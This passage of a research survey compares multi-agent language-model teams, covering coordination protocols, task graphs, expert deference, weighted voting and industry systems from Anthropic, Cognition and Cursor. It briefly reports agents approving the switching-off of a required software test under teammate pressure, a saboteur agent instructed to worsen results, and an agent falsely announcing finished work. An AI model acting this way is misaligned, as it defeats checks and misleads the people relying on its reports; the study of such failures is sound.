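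A second program, trained on past runs, picks one of four structures: a line in which each agent builds on the previous agent's work, a star of parallel workers, a loop in which a critic sends work back, or a planner that directs the other agents. Its training rewards correct answers, adds a bonus for unspent money and penalises overspending.

On short Python problems, BAMAS solved 82.6% at an average cost of $0.000529 per problem. MetaGPT with DeepSeek-V3 solved 82.2% at $0.003735, so BAMAS was 86% cheaper. On school mathematics, BAMAS scored 95.3% and cost 62% less than a team built with the AutoGen framework, which scored 95.4%. BAMAS rarely went over budget, and at worst did so on 30 of 1,000 advanced mathematics problems.

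The program never chose the planner. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the planner's cost and the risk that a bad plan will spoil every later step. The problems were also short, so there was little to plan. In a planner-led team, BAMAS would make the strongest model the planner. But in an experiment by Kim and colleagues on BrowseComp-Plus, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers in all three model families (42% against 37% with Claude models, for example). This conflicts with Sabbatella's estimate that the manager's model matters most, though both experiments were small.

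BAMAS always uses at least two agents, and the paper has no single-agent baseline. The closest substitute is a pair of DeepSeek agents working in sequence, which scored 95.1% on school mathematics at a cost of 616. BAMAS scored 0.2 points higher and cost 543, only 12% less. A single DeepSeek agent would have cost less than the pair and might have cost less than BAMAS.

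## Roles and tasks that agents choose for themselves

BAMAS, like most of the systems described so far, determines who does what before the agents start work. Agents can instead choose their own roles or take tasks from a shared list. This lets them adapt to needs that emerge during the work, but two agents may do the same job while another is left undone.

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) reports more than 25,000 task runs in 20,810 configurations, with eight models and 4 to 256 agents. The study mainly compares four protocols, or sets of rules for dividing the work.

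### One task under four protocols

One of Dochkina's example tasks is to plan a company's move to zero-trust security, in which a device gets no special access just for being on the office network. Suppose a team of eight agents receives this task.

- Coordinator: one agent reads the task and gives every other agent a role, such as listing the company's systems or writing the access rules. The others then work at the same time.
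- Sequential: the agents work one after another. The first might list the systems. The second reads the list and decides to write access rules for them. An agent that has nothing useful to add can sit the task out.
- Broadcast: all the agents announce the roles they intend to take. Each then reads the announcements and makes its final choice.
- Shared: each agent sees which roles agents took in earlier tasks, then chooses a role and works without knowing what the others are choosing now.

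A judge model rated each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The quality score is the sum of these ratings divided by 16, so it ranges from 0.25 to 1. The pilot ran eight agents on GPT-4.1 mini, and the later test ran 16 on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Protocol | Who chooses the roles | What agents see of the current work | Model calls for 8 agents | Pilot | Later test |
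|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent | Their assignments | 9 | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | Each agent | Finished work of earlier agents | 8 | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | Each agent | Other agents' intentions | 16 | 0.510 | not reported |
| Shared | Each agent | Nothing | 8 | 0.503 | not reported |

In the later test, the sequential team scored 14% higher than the coordinator's team, a lead of 1.7 points on the judge's 16-point scale. The lead was about 12% with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. The fully autonomous Shared protocol came last in the pilot, much as the independent teams did on most of Kim and colleagues' benchmarks.

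In the pilot, the best protocol, Sequential, scored 44% higher than the worst, Shared. Dochkina also describes this figure as the share of quality variation that the protocol explains, but a relative gap between two scores doesn't measure that.

### Free roles or finished work?

Dochkina recommends giving agents a mission, a protocol and a capable model instead of assigned roles. But agents in the sequential protocol both choose their own roles and read the finished work of earlier agents before they begin. Under the coordinator protocol, workers are assigned roles and all start together, so they cannot build on each other's results. Separating the effect of choosing roles from that of seeing earlier work would require a fifth protocol, in which a coordinator assigns the roles and the agents then work in turn.

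The pilot suggests that seeing colleagues' finished work matters more than knowing what they intend to do. Among teams whose members worked at the same time, the one with assigned roles scored 0.640. The two with free roles scored 0.510 when members knew their colleagues' intentions and 0.503 when they didn't.

Dochkina also compared free and fixed roles more directly, in teams of eight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5% higher with free roles than with fixed ones (0.594 vs. 0.574), a difference of 0.3 points on the judge's 16-point scale. GLM-5 scored 9.6% lower with free roles (0.519 vs. 0.574), a difference of 0.9 points. Dochkina reports no significance test for either result.

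Dochkina's explanation is that only models above a certain level of ability benefit from choosing their roles, but two models are too few to establish such a threshold. GLM-5's results also count against the idea that free roles make the sequential protocol better. Free roles lowered its score in the direct comparison, yet it still did 12% better when its agents worked in turn than under a coordinator, probably because they could read one another's work.

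An experiment in which agents had no choice of task points the same way. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave two coding agents one fixed request each for changes to the same program. Some pairs of requests called for conflicting edits to the same code, and others required two new pieces of code to fit together. These are the shares of pairs in which the final program met both requests, using Claude Opus 4.8:

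| Arrangement | Conflicting edits | Pieces that must fit together |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents work at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| The second agent starts from the first one's finished code | 54% | 77% |
| One agent receives both requests | 62% | 86% |

Agents working in turn used about as many tokens as agents working at the same time. The rise from 57% to 77% could be due to chance, but six set-ups with open models showed similar gains, from 19% to 60% and from 53% to 71% on average. The effect may be smaller for written plans, which can overlap without breaking.

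More information about another agent's work did not always help. When Mediratta and colleagues also showed agents the history of each other's edits, agents overwrote earlier work in 30% of handovers, up from 15%. Judging from the records, agents often seem to have mistaken the labelled edits for failed attempts at their own request.

### Waiting time and very large teams

The sequential protocol gets slower as the team grows. If each contribution takes a minute, 16 agents working in turn need 16 minutes, while a coordinator and its parallel workers need about two. Dochkina suggests having agents work in batches, with each batch reading what earlier batches produced, but has not yet tested this.

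The runs with 256 agents probably didn't use the sequential protocol. The average time rose only from 10.9 minutes with 64 agents to 13.0 minutes with 256, which would hardly be possible if each agent waited for all the earlier ones. The 256-agent runs also used the easiest of four task levels, on which 64 agents already scored 0.964. With 256 agents, the score was 0.967 and about 45% of the agents sat out. Four times as many agents cost 4.6 times as much, although Dochkina describes the scaling as sub-linear.

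Teams of eight invented 5,006 different role names. Dochkina treats this as evidence of flexible specialisation, but the count can't show whether agents with different role names did different work.

The experiment used only synthetic tasks and language-model judges. Dochkina notes that such judges may prefer longer answers, which could favour a protocol in which each agent adds to earlier agents' work. The experiment also has no single-agent baseline, so it can't show whether 16 agents wrote a better security plan than one would have.

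### How dependencies limit the gain from more agents

Agents can also choose tasks instead of roles. In *Language model teams as distributed systems*, Mieczkowski and colleagues tested this with teams of one to five agents on three small programming projects: a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data and a set of drawing functions. Each project had twenty subtasks, each requiring one Python function. All agents in a team used the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

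The researchers varied how many subtasks depended on earlier ones. In the mathematics library, for example, the function for the variance needs the one for the mean, which needs the one for the sum. If every subtask takes equally long, a chain of ten needs at least ten steps. One agent needs twenty steps for the whole project, so no team can finish it more than twice as fast. Amdahl's law gives these limits:

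| Project structure | Longest chain | Limit with 5 agents | Limit with any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 subtasks | 3.6 times as fast | 10 times |
| Mixed | 10 subtasks | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| Highly serial | 16 subtasks | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |

The formula is only an approximation for the mixed project, because it assumes that no other work gets done while an agent works through the chain. One agent could write the ten linked functions while another wrote the ten independent ones. Two agents could then finish in ten steps, and adding a third would not make the project faster.

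In the first experiment, a program assigned the subtasks before work began and gave each chain to a single agent. As predicted, teams gained the most speed on the highly parallel projects, where they were about 2.2 times as fast as one agent, and almost none on the highly serial ones. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short of Amdahl's limit on the parallel projects, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 roughly reached it.

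### Assigned and self-claimed tasks

In the second experiment, the agents claimed subtasks themselves. Before each round, every agent saw a list of the subtasks and their current owners. All the agents then acted at the same time.

| Median result | Assigned by a program | Claimed by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests during the work | 4 | 19 |
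| Wait for the slowest agent in a round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |
| Token multiple minus speed multiple | 0.02 | 1.17 |

The typical self-claiming team was slower than one agent. Its members edited the same file at once, overwrote each other's files, or started on a function before the ones it depended on were ready. In one run, three agents claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three.

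Self-claiming teams also sent more messages and had more idle rounds, in which an agent used tokens without completing anything. One Claude agent sent the same message saying it was still blocked for 13 rounds in a row. Assigned teams had idle members too, especially when most of the work had to be done in sequence. On the highly serial projects, assigned teams used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent but were only 1.13 times as fast.

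The last row of the table is the token multiple minus the speed multiple. For example, a team that uses three times the tokens of one agent and works twice as fast has a difference of 1. For self-claiming teams, token use rose with the number of agents but speed did not.

The one clear advantage of self-claiming was that a slow agent held up the others less, because its colleagues could pick up unfinished work.

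The results may overstate how well self-claiming teams perform, because Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that reached the limit on rounds, and all 91 repeats were for self-claiming teams. But the assigned teams also had an advantage. The program that divided their work knew every subtask and dependency in advance, whereas a planning agent has to work these out and may get them wrong.

### A task graph that agents can change

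Several of the same researchers then combined assigning tasks to agents with letting agents claim their own. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) describes LATTE, in which a leader and four workers share a graph of the task. Each node is a subtask, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first must be finished before the second can start. The frontier is the set of waiting subtasks whose prerequisites are all complete. If the frontier contains two subtasks and all four workers are free, the program starts only two workers.

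One of the test tasks was to find patterns in 400 employee records whose column names did not indicate what the columns contained. The leader might begin with one subtask, cleaning the data. The worker that cleans the data discovers which columns hold salaries and departments, and adds a subtask for each. Idle workers can claim the new subtasks without waiting for the leader. If two workers claim the same one, the first claim counts. The program alerts the leader when a worker has done nothing for four rounds, and the leader can then give that worker's subtask to another worker.

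The other tasks were to fix eight errors in a signal-processing library and to extend a text-processing library. Mieczkowski and colleagues compared LATTE with four other kinds of five-agent team, running each ten times per task with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and again with GPT-5.2. Token and time figures cover successful runs only:

| Team | Accuracy | Tokens | Minutes | Overwrites per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
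| LATTE | 80% | 148,000 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Five equal agents | 74% | 419,000 | 3.7 | 35.4 |
| Leader and workers, no graph | 70% | 379,000 | 5.9 | 22.8 |
| Graph fixed at the start | 58% | 297,000 | 6.0 | not reported |
| MetaGPT | 34% | 397,000 | 11.5 | not reported |

LATTE's main advantage over the five equal agents was that it used about a third as many tokens. The differences in accuracy and time could be due to chance. Much of the token saving probably came from not calling agents that had nothing to do. LATTE's agents were active in 48.7% of rounds on average, compared with all rounds for the equal agents.

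The five equal agents also finished faster than the leader and workers without a graph, and were slightly more accurate. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, assigned tasks led to faster work. The results probably differ because a program with a complete list of subtasks made the earlier assignments, while this leader had to work out the division and broadcast it in messages, and a leader is only an advantage if it divides the work well.

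LATTE's ability to change its graph mattered most when agents learned about the task as they went. On debugging, LATTE scored 100% and the version with a fixed graph scored 44%. On the library extension, where the agents knew from the start which functions to write, both scored 40%. However, the fixed version also prevented agents from claiming tasks, reassigning stalled work or adding checks. Any of these restrictions could have contributed to the gap on debugging, and no version removed only self-claiming.

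MetaGPT scored low partly because its design did not match the test. Mieczkowski and colleagues used its original 2023 code, in which the architect agent decides where to put files, and it did not always choose the locations the task required. The comparison also has no single-agent baseline, and the researchers say one agent would be enough for short or simple tasks.

### A task list without a leader

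With newer models, agents can successfully claim their own tasks without a permanent leader. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents DeLM, in which the first agent proposes how to divide the work and any agent can then add or claim tasks. An agent can hold only one unfinished task at a time. All agents can see what the others are working on, and they record useful findings and failed attempts in a shared log as they work. Each agent submits its own complete solution, which can include files that other agents wrote.

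The table gives results on ten long command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. In the teams with helpers, a main agent uses the standard features of the coding tools Codex and Claude Code to create the helpers and collect their results.

| Model | Arrangement | Accuracy | Minutes | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | One agent | 71.7% | 26.9 | $9.01 |
| | Main agent with helpers | 71.7% | 20.0 | $25.80 |
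| | DeLM, two agents | 85.0% | 17.5 | $13.65 |
| | DeLM, four agents | 81.7% | 13.2 | $23.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | One agent | 81.7% | 130.8 | $20.31 |
| | Main agent with helpers | 80.0% | 138.6 | $30.88 |
| | DeLM, two agents | 93.3% | 64.8 | $17.91 |
| | DeLM, four agents | 89.2% | 52.5 | $29.98 |

With Claude Opus 5.5, two DeLM agents were more accurate than one agent, took half the time and cost 12% less. With GPT-6 Astra, they cost 52% more. The main agents with helpers were no more accurate than a single agent and cost much more. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that such helpers had mixed effects on success and used 1.41 to 3.31 times the tokens.

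Mao and colleagues chose only ten tasks, each of which took a single GPT-6 Astra agent between 15 minutes and an hour. A team has more work to divide in tasks this long than in twenty short functions.

When Mao and colleagues hid what each agent was working on, the two agents claimed overlapping work, so their speed fell to 0.87 times that of a single agent with GPT-6 Astra and 0.82 times with Claude Opus 5.5. The earlier self-claiming teams had a similar result, 0.88 times. Those teams had a list of who owned each task, but it was updated only between rounds, so agents could still choose the same task at the same time. DeLM's agents can check the list at any time. In one run, an agent saw that another agent had already claimed the search it was running, so it stopped the search and went back to another part of the design.

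Sharing finished parts can also lower accuracy in larger teams. Four DeLM agents were faster than two but 3 to 4 percentage points less accurate. Each of the four builds less of its own solution and copies more from the others, so an error in one shared part can end up in several submissions.

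## Whether a team uses its best member

A team can include a member with the right answer and still give a wrong one. Selecting models by their test scores, or keeping the agents that colleagues rate highly, puts capable members on the team, but the others still have to recognise when a teammate knows best and follow it. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, ICML, 2026) tests whether they do.

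The teams had no leader and no assigned roles. Four agents first answered alone, then shared their answers and talked for four rounds, speaking in a new random order each time. Each agent then gave a final answer, and the most common one became the team's.

### One expert among four

In two tasks from research on human groups, the team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. The error is the sum of the distances between each item's place in the team's ranking and its place in a ranking by NASA or the US Coast Guard. Random rankings have an average error of about 75. In a third task, the team ranks four candidates for student president, and the facts that all members share point to the wrong winner.

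Pappu and colleagues made one agent the expert by giving it the official reasoning about the items or all the hidden facts about the candidates. They told some teams which member was the expert. In a control experiment, all four agents received the expert's information. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

| Average error | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Four experts |
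|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon crash | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht fire | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Naming the expert made almost no difference in the survival tasks, even though the prompt told members to adopt the expert's whole ranking and change it only for specific reasons. It helped more in the election task. In earlier studies that Pappu and colleagues cite, human groups did match their expert once they knew who it was.

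Four experts did about as well as one, so discussion alone did not cause the loss. The voting rule may have contributed, because a lone expert has only one vote in four.

Agents do defer if the instructions are strong enough. For the Moon task, an automatic prompt search produced a prompt that told members to copy the expert exactly. The team's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. But if the other members only copy the expert, there is little reason to include them.

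### The synergy gap

To compare tasks with different scales, Pappu and colleagues use the relative synergy gap. If E is the expert's accuracy and T is the team's, the gap is

(E − T) / E

so it is 0 when the team matches its expert. For errors, where lower is better, the gap is (T − E) / E.

They also measured the gap on five benchmarks, using 100 questions and a different team of four models for each. Here the expert on each question is whichever member had the right answer, so E is the share of questions that at least one member answered correctly. The gap was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where E was 47.5% and the team scored 28%, giving a gap of (47.5 − 28) / 47.5 = 41.1%. The smallest gap was 6.3%.

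| Accuracy (%) | Vote without discussion | Discussion | Best single model | Discussion, expert named | At least one member right | Gap | Gap, expert named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 83 | 86 | 86.5 | 86 | 91.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73 | 76 | 78 | 83 | 88.8 | 14.4 | 6.5 |
| SimpleQA | 44 | 51 | 52 | 60 | 62.3 | 18.1 | 3.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14 | 28 | 29 | 36 | 47.5 | 41.1 | 24.2 |
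| MATH-500 | 61 | 63 | 73.5 | 75 | 79.0 | 20.3 | 5.1 |

The paper describes these gaps as losses against a team's best member, which makes the teams sound worse than they were. Compared with the best single model, the teams were at most two points behind on four benchmarks and 10.5 points behind on MATH-500. A team also can't always meet the standard of "at least one member right". If four agents guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would be right 68% of the time, but the team couldn't tell which one.

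Discussion helped the teams follow their strongest model. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 scored 29% alone, and its three teammates scored between 12.5% and 15%. A vote without discussion scored 14% because the weaker models outvoted GPT-5. With discussion, the team scored 28%.

Comparing results with and without a named expert separates failure to identify the expert from failure to defer to it. On Humanity's Last Exam, naming the expert raised the score from 28% to 36%, so failure to identify the expert accounts for 8 points of the 19.5-point gap and failure to defer accounts for the other 11.5. Across all five benchmarks, naming the expert closed just over half of the gap. Pappu and colleagues conclude that failure to defer is the main problem, which fits the survival tasks much better than the benchmarks. This may be because members can gradually adjust a survival task's ranking of 15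 items but have to accept or reject a single benchmark answer.

Pappu and colleagues chose the expert by checking who was right, a method no firm could use. In the SimpleQA prompt, they told the team that the expert's first answer was known to be correct.

The samples are also small. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points, so 28% and 29% can't be reliably told apart. The teams were deliberately uneven, and some included models as old as GPT-3.5. A firm that chooses members of similar strength would lose less when they fail to defer to the best one.

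### Splitting the difference

The transcripts show how teams failed to use the expert's knowledge. In one Moon conversation, some members wanted to move a heating unit up the list. The expert objected that the crew would be on the sunlit side and that spacesuits control temperature. Another member called these points valid, then proposed ranking the unit eighth as a compromise.

Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label compromise, concession and deference in about 30 conversations per task, all with a named expert. In the Moon and election tasks, the gap between the team and its expert was larger when members proposed more compromises (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69) and when the expert gave way more often (0.58 and 0.61). It was smaller when members deferred to the expert more often (−0.44 and −0.68). None of the correlations was significant in the yacht task. These correlations don't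 prove that compromise caused the errors, because a team that starts further from its expert also has more to compromise on.

Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages this habit, but they did not compare models before and after such training.

The gap also grew as team size increased from two agents to four and eight, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.59. Each team still had only one expert, so the expert's share of the team fell from a half to an eighth. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of team size from the effect of the expert being outnumbered.

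### Why one saboteur does little damage

In another test, Pappu and colleagues used teams with no expert, gave one agent the worst possible ranking, and told it to make the team's result worse. The teams' errors barely increased in either survival task.

Simple averaging shows why the same habit can hold back an expert and limit a saboteur. If a team of n members averages their rankings of an item, and one member differs from the rest by d places, that member moves the result by d/n places. In a team of four, an expert who ranks an item third when the others rank it eleventh moves the result to ninth. A saboteur who ranks an item last, in fifteenth place, when the others rank it third moves the result to sixth. Giving one member a larger weight, w, raises its influence to w × d, whether it is an expert or a saboteur.

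The protection may be weaker than this test suggests. The test had only three runs per condition, and a ranking that is wrong everywhere is easy to distrust. In the *Among Us* experiments, a single misaligned model did lower a group's scores.

### Weighted votes

A weighted vote gives accurate members more influence without letting one member decide everything. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weights for questions with K options. A member with accuracy x gets the weight

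ln((K − 1) × x / (1 − x))

With four options, an accuracy of 90% gives a weight of 3.30 and an accuracy of 60% gives 1.50. Two members at 60% have a combined weight of 3.01, which is too low to outvote the one at 90%, but two members at 70% have a combined weight of 3.89, which is enough.

The derivation assumes that members err independently. It also gives each member one weight for all questions, so the weights don't adjust when the expert changes from question to question.

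Ai and colleagues tested the weights with four models, estimating each model's accuracy from how often it agreed with the others. On MMLU, the weighted vote scored 90.4%, compared with 89.3% for a majority vote and 91.0% for the best single model. On two other datasets, it beat the best single model by about half a percentage point. On the MMLU questions where at least two models chose the same wrong option, the weighted vote raised accuracy from 17% to 25%, but it still got most of them wrong.

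### Letting one member decide

Another option is to let the team discuss the problem and have one member choose the answer. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had a team of three models develop its own strategies from 15 practice problems. One of the models, o3-mini, studied the team's past conversations and wrote up to ten strategies, each with its own roles and phases of discussion. The team then ran every strategy on each new problem, and o3-mini judged the written solutions.

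On mathematics and physics, the team averaged 66.7%, compared with 48.8% for its best member. At least one member got the right answer working alone on 59.0% of the problems, so the team sometimes found answers that none of its members had. Part of the gain came from extra attempts, since o3-mini alone scored 58.7% when it went through the same steps with a similar budget.

A second team, working on knowledge and logic, scored 72.8%, while one model going through the steps alone scored 72.1%. At least one of the team's candidate solutions was right on 87.9% of the questions, so the judge often failed to pick a correct answer when there was one. Across eight benchmarks, teams gained more over their best member where outside models could more reliably tell right reasoning from wrong (rank correlation 0.90). A judge therefore probably helps most when a good argument is easy to check.

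*Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (Hwang, Choi and Lee, 2026) studied teams that revise their own rules through practice. In the successful teams, the most capable member became the chair and most of the others stepped back. The best result was 25 points above that of a strong agent that had practised alone. Performance also depended on the strong model's role. On GAIA, before any practice, a team with one strong model scored 48.3 when that model did the web research and at most 28.3 when it had another role.

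Choosing among finished answers is different from managing the work. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ten agents shared notes on a forum, and a program scored every submission and kept the best, so no vote could override the best member. On one machine-learning task, such a team averaged 79.0, compared with 69.1 for the best of ten separate agents. Teams did worse when one agent assigned the work to the others. The method requires a program that can score answers, and firms don't have one for most reports and plans.

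Each of these arrangements gives up some protection against sabotage. If the deciding member is the saboteur, its influence rises from d/n to d. Weights based on test records protect only against members that test badly.

### When a teammate causes trouble

Newer models also tend to give way under pressure, according to Wu, Pappu and colleagues in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (November 2026). Their benchmark has 240 tasks adapted from accident reports, clinical cases, coding tests and negotiations. A model works with up to four teammates, one of which follows a script to create a problem, such as pressing for an unsafe shortcut.

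Wu and colleagues scored 25,960 runs of 19 models. Each model did every task alone, then with a well-behaved team, and then three times with a teammate that created a problem. Only tasks the model solved alone counted, so a low score reflects its teamwork rather than a lack of ability. Scores were between 20.2 points (Gemini 4 Argon) and 46.6 points (DeepSeek V4 Pro) lower when a teammate created a problem than with the well-behaved team.

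These are average scores for five leading closed models and seven open-weight ones:

| What the model has to do | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Report a teammate's misconduct | 100 | 78 |
| Resist pressure to do something unsafe | 96 | 75 |
| Draw out a fact that a teammate holds | 88 | 30 |
| Keep the team on its main task | 83 | 53 |
| Repair work taken over from a dishonest model | 81 | 45 |
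| Act on a need that is nobody's job | 73 | 16 |
| Bring back an upset colleague | 45 | 9 |
| Hold out for the best joint deal | 16 | 25 |

In the negotiations behind the last row, the leading models almost always asked what the teammate needed. When the teammate threatened to leave, they accepted its weaker offer in 81% of runs. Even with these compromises, the deals averaged 95% of the best possible joint value.

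Claude Opus 5.5 approved an unsafe request to switch off a required software test in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four or more did. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon never approved it.

In 62% of the leading models' failures, the model had named or questioned the problem but didn't resolve it. Similarly, Pappu and colleagues' teams identified the expert but still didn't follow it.

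### Choosing members by solo scores

Solo scores are a good first filter for teammates. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between their teamwork score and a public index of general ability. Solo scores are less useful for choosing between models of similar ability. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were less than a point apart on the index, but Gemini scored 11 points higher as a teammate. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest index score and came fourth in teamwork.

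A strong member doesn't necessarily help the other members coordinate better, either. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compared six mixed teams with teams made of copies of the same models. The mixed teams mostly did better on the basic tasks, but all six scored lower on coordination, by 3.3 points on average.

Solo scores can also show when a team is a bad idea. On MATH-500, the best model was 14 points ahead of the next one, and the discussing team scored 10.5 points lower than that model did alone. When one model is that far ahead, whoever builds the team needs a reliable way to tell when the other models are right before letting them vote.

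Wu and colleagues tested one model at a time beside a scripted teammate, so it is still unknown whether a high teamwork score makes a whole team more accurate.

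## What companies report from systems in use

Most of the teams described so far worked on test questions for a few minutes. Several companies have published accounts of how their agent teams work in products that customers use, or on software projects that last for days.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the feature that lets Claude research a question on the web and in a user's documents. A lead agent reads the request, writes a plan and creates subagents, usually three to five, which search at the same time. Each subagent has its own context and returns its findings to the lead agent, which combines them and decides whether more research is needed. Another agent then matches the report's claims to their sources.

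The system is top-down, because the lead agent decides what jobs each request needs. In the main test, Claude Opus 4 led subagents running on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and the team did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research questions. Anthropic doesn't give the two scores, but if the maximum was 100%, the single agent can't have scored above about 53%. One task was to list every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team succeeded by dividing the search among subagents, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

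Part of the gain probably came from using more tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Anthropic found that the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic reports no test that gave a team and a single agent the same token budget. However, a single agent might not have been able to make good use of a team's budget, since its context held only 200,000 tokens.

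Early versions of Anthropic's lead agent sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question. They also gave subagents vague instructions. When told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic changed the prompt so that the lead agent gives each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits. The prompt also suggests team sizes, from one agent for a simple fact to more than ten for complex research.

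A language model graded the reports on accuracy, citations, completeness and choice of sources. Human testers found that the agents preferred websites written to rank highly in search results over better sources such as academic papers. Automatic tests had missed this problem.

Anthropic advised against using teams when all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, as it said they do in most coding. In a later guide to multi-agent systems, Anthropic reports an experiment that divided work among a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, much as MetaGPT does. The agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic recommends dividing work by what each agent needs to know, so the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests.

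### The argument for one continuous context

Cognition makes the coding agent Devin. In June 2025, its co-founder Walden Yan published a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents", which advised most developers against such systems. *Context Engineering* (Antonelli, 2025) quotes Cognition's view that giving a model the right context is "effectively the #1 job of engineers building AI agents".

Yan explained the reasoning in an interview, jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). An agent makes many small, unstated decisions, such as the style of a drawing or the way one piece of code calls another. Suppose one agent builds the background for a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes, and another agent draws the bird. Both may follow their instructions, yet the background could look like a Super Mario game and the bird like something from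 a different game.

One remedy is to show every subagent everything the main agent has read and done. This passes on the decisions made before the work was divided, but agents working at the same time still can't see each other's decisions. Yan therefore recommends using a single agent or having agents work one after another, with each seeing all the earlier work. The experiments in which coding agents did better working in turn support this advice, though Yan offers examples instead of measurements.

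The argument is weaker for long tasks, because a complete record of the work eventually becomes too long for the model's context. Cognition trained a separate model to summarise earlier work, but a summary can leave out an important decision, just as a message between agents can. Anthropic found in tests on long tasks that summaries were not enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it restarted the agent with an empty context and a handover note, which used extra tokens and time. A long project assigned to one agent may therefore be done by a series of agents, each starting from the previous one's notes.

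The argument also applies less to agents that only gather information. Yan accepts subagents that read files and report back, because they make few decisions that could conflict. Anthropic's research subagents do similar work, so the two companies' advice differed less than the title of Yan's post suggests.

In April 2026, Yan revised this position. The new summary on Cognition's blog describes a narrower kind of team that works, in which several agents can contribute ideas about the code but only one changes it ("writes stay single-threaded"). ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) lists the arrangements Cognition uses. In one, a separate agent reviews the code. In another, a small, fast model gets help with selected problems from a larger, more expensive model, called a "smart friend", so the members differ in model as well as instructions.

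Cognition also sells a version of Devin that divides a large task among several Devins, each on its own virtual machine. The separate machines stop the agents from overwriting each other's files, but the agents can still make incompatible decisions, so the original objection applies here too.

### Cursor's planners and workers

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, tried several ways of organising agents before it had hundreds of them write a web browser in January 2026. Fortune (2026) compared the result to a software team. The company's own accounts, Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, and Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describe these designs:

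1. A single agent wrote a detailed plan and then received repeated reminders to keep going. It lost track of its work and often announced that it had finished when it hadn't.
2. Equal agents chose their own tasks and recorded them in a shared file.
3. A planner wrote the plan, an executor handed out the tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether another round was needed. Each round had to wait for the slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change until the next round.
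4. One executor planned, supervised and checked the work continuously. It had too many jobs, and sometimes stopped creating tasks or wrote the code itself.
5. Planners created tasks for workers, and could hand part of the project to planners below them.

The equal agents had to lock the shared file before changing it, so that two of them would not claim the same task. Some forgot to release the lock, and others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents got about as much done as one to three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting. Cursor then replaced the locks with a check that rejected an agent's change if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more reliable, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the difficult parts.

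In Cursor's final design, planners write no code. Each worker receives one task and its own copy of the code, works without contacting other workers, and sends a report to the planner that created the task. The system wrote over a million lines of code in about a week. Cursor began choosing a different model for each role when one performed better. GPT-5.2, for example, planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, which was trained specifically for coding.

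Lin reports that requiring every change to be free of errors nearly stopped the system, because many agents rushed to fix the same small mistake. Cursor therefore accepted a low, steady rate of errors and planned to fix them before any release. It had also tried an "integrator" agent that checked and combined all the work, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Cursor reports using trillions of tokens but gives no price, and it later admitted that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

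Separate planners probably helped, because they were responsible for the hard problems, which the equal agents had avoided. However, Cursor tried the designs one after another and changed the prompts as it went, and Lin says the prompts mattered more than the models or the software around them. The accounts include no scores that would separate the effect of the planners from that of the prompts.

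### A compiler built without an orchestrator

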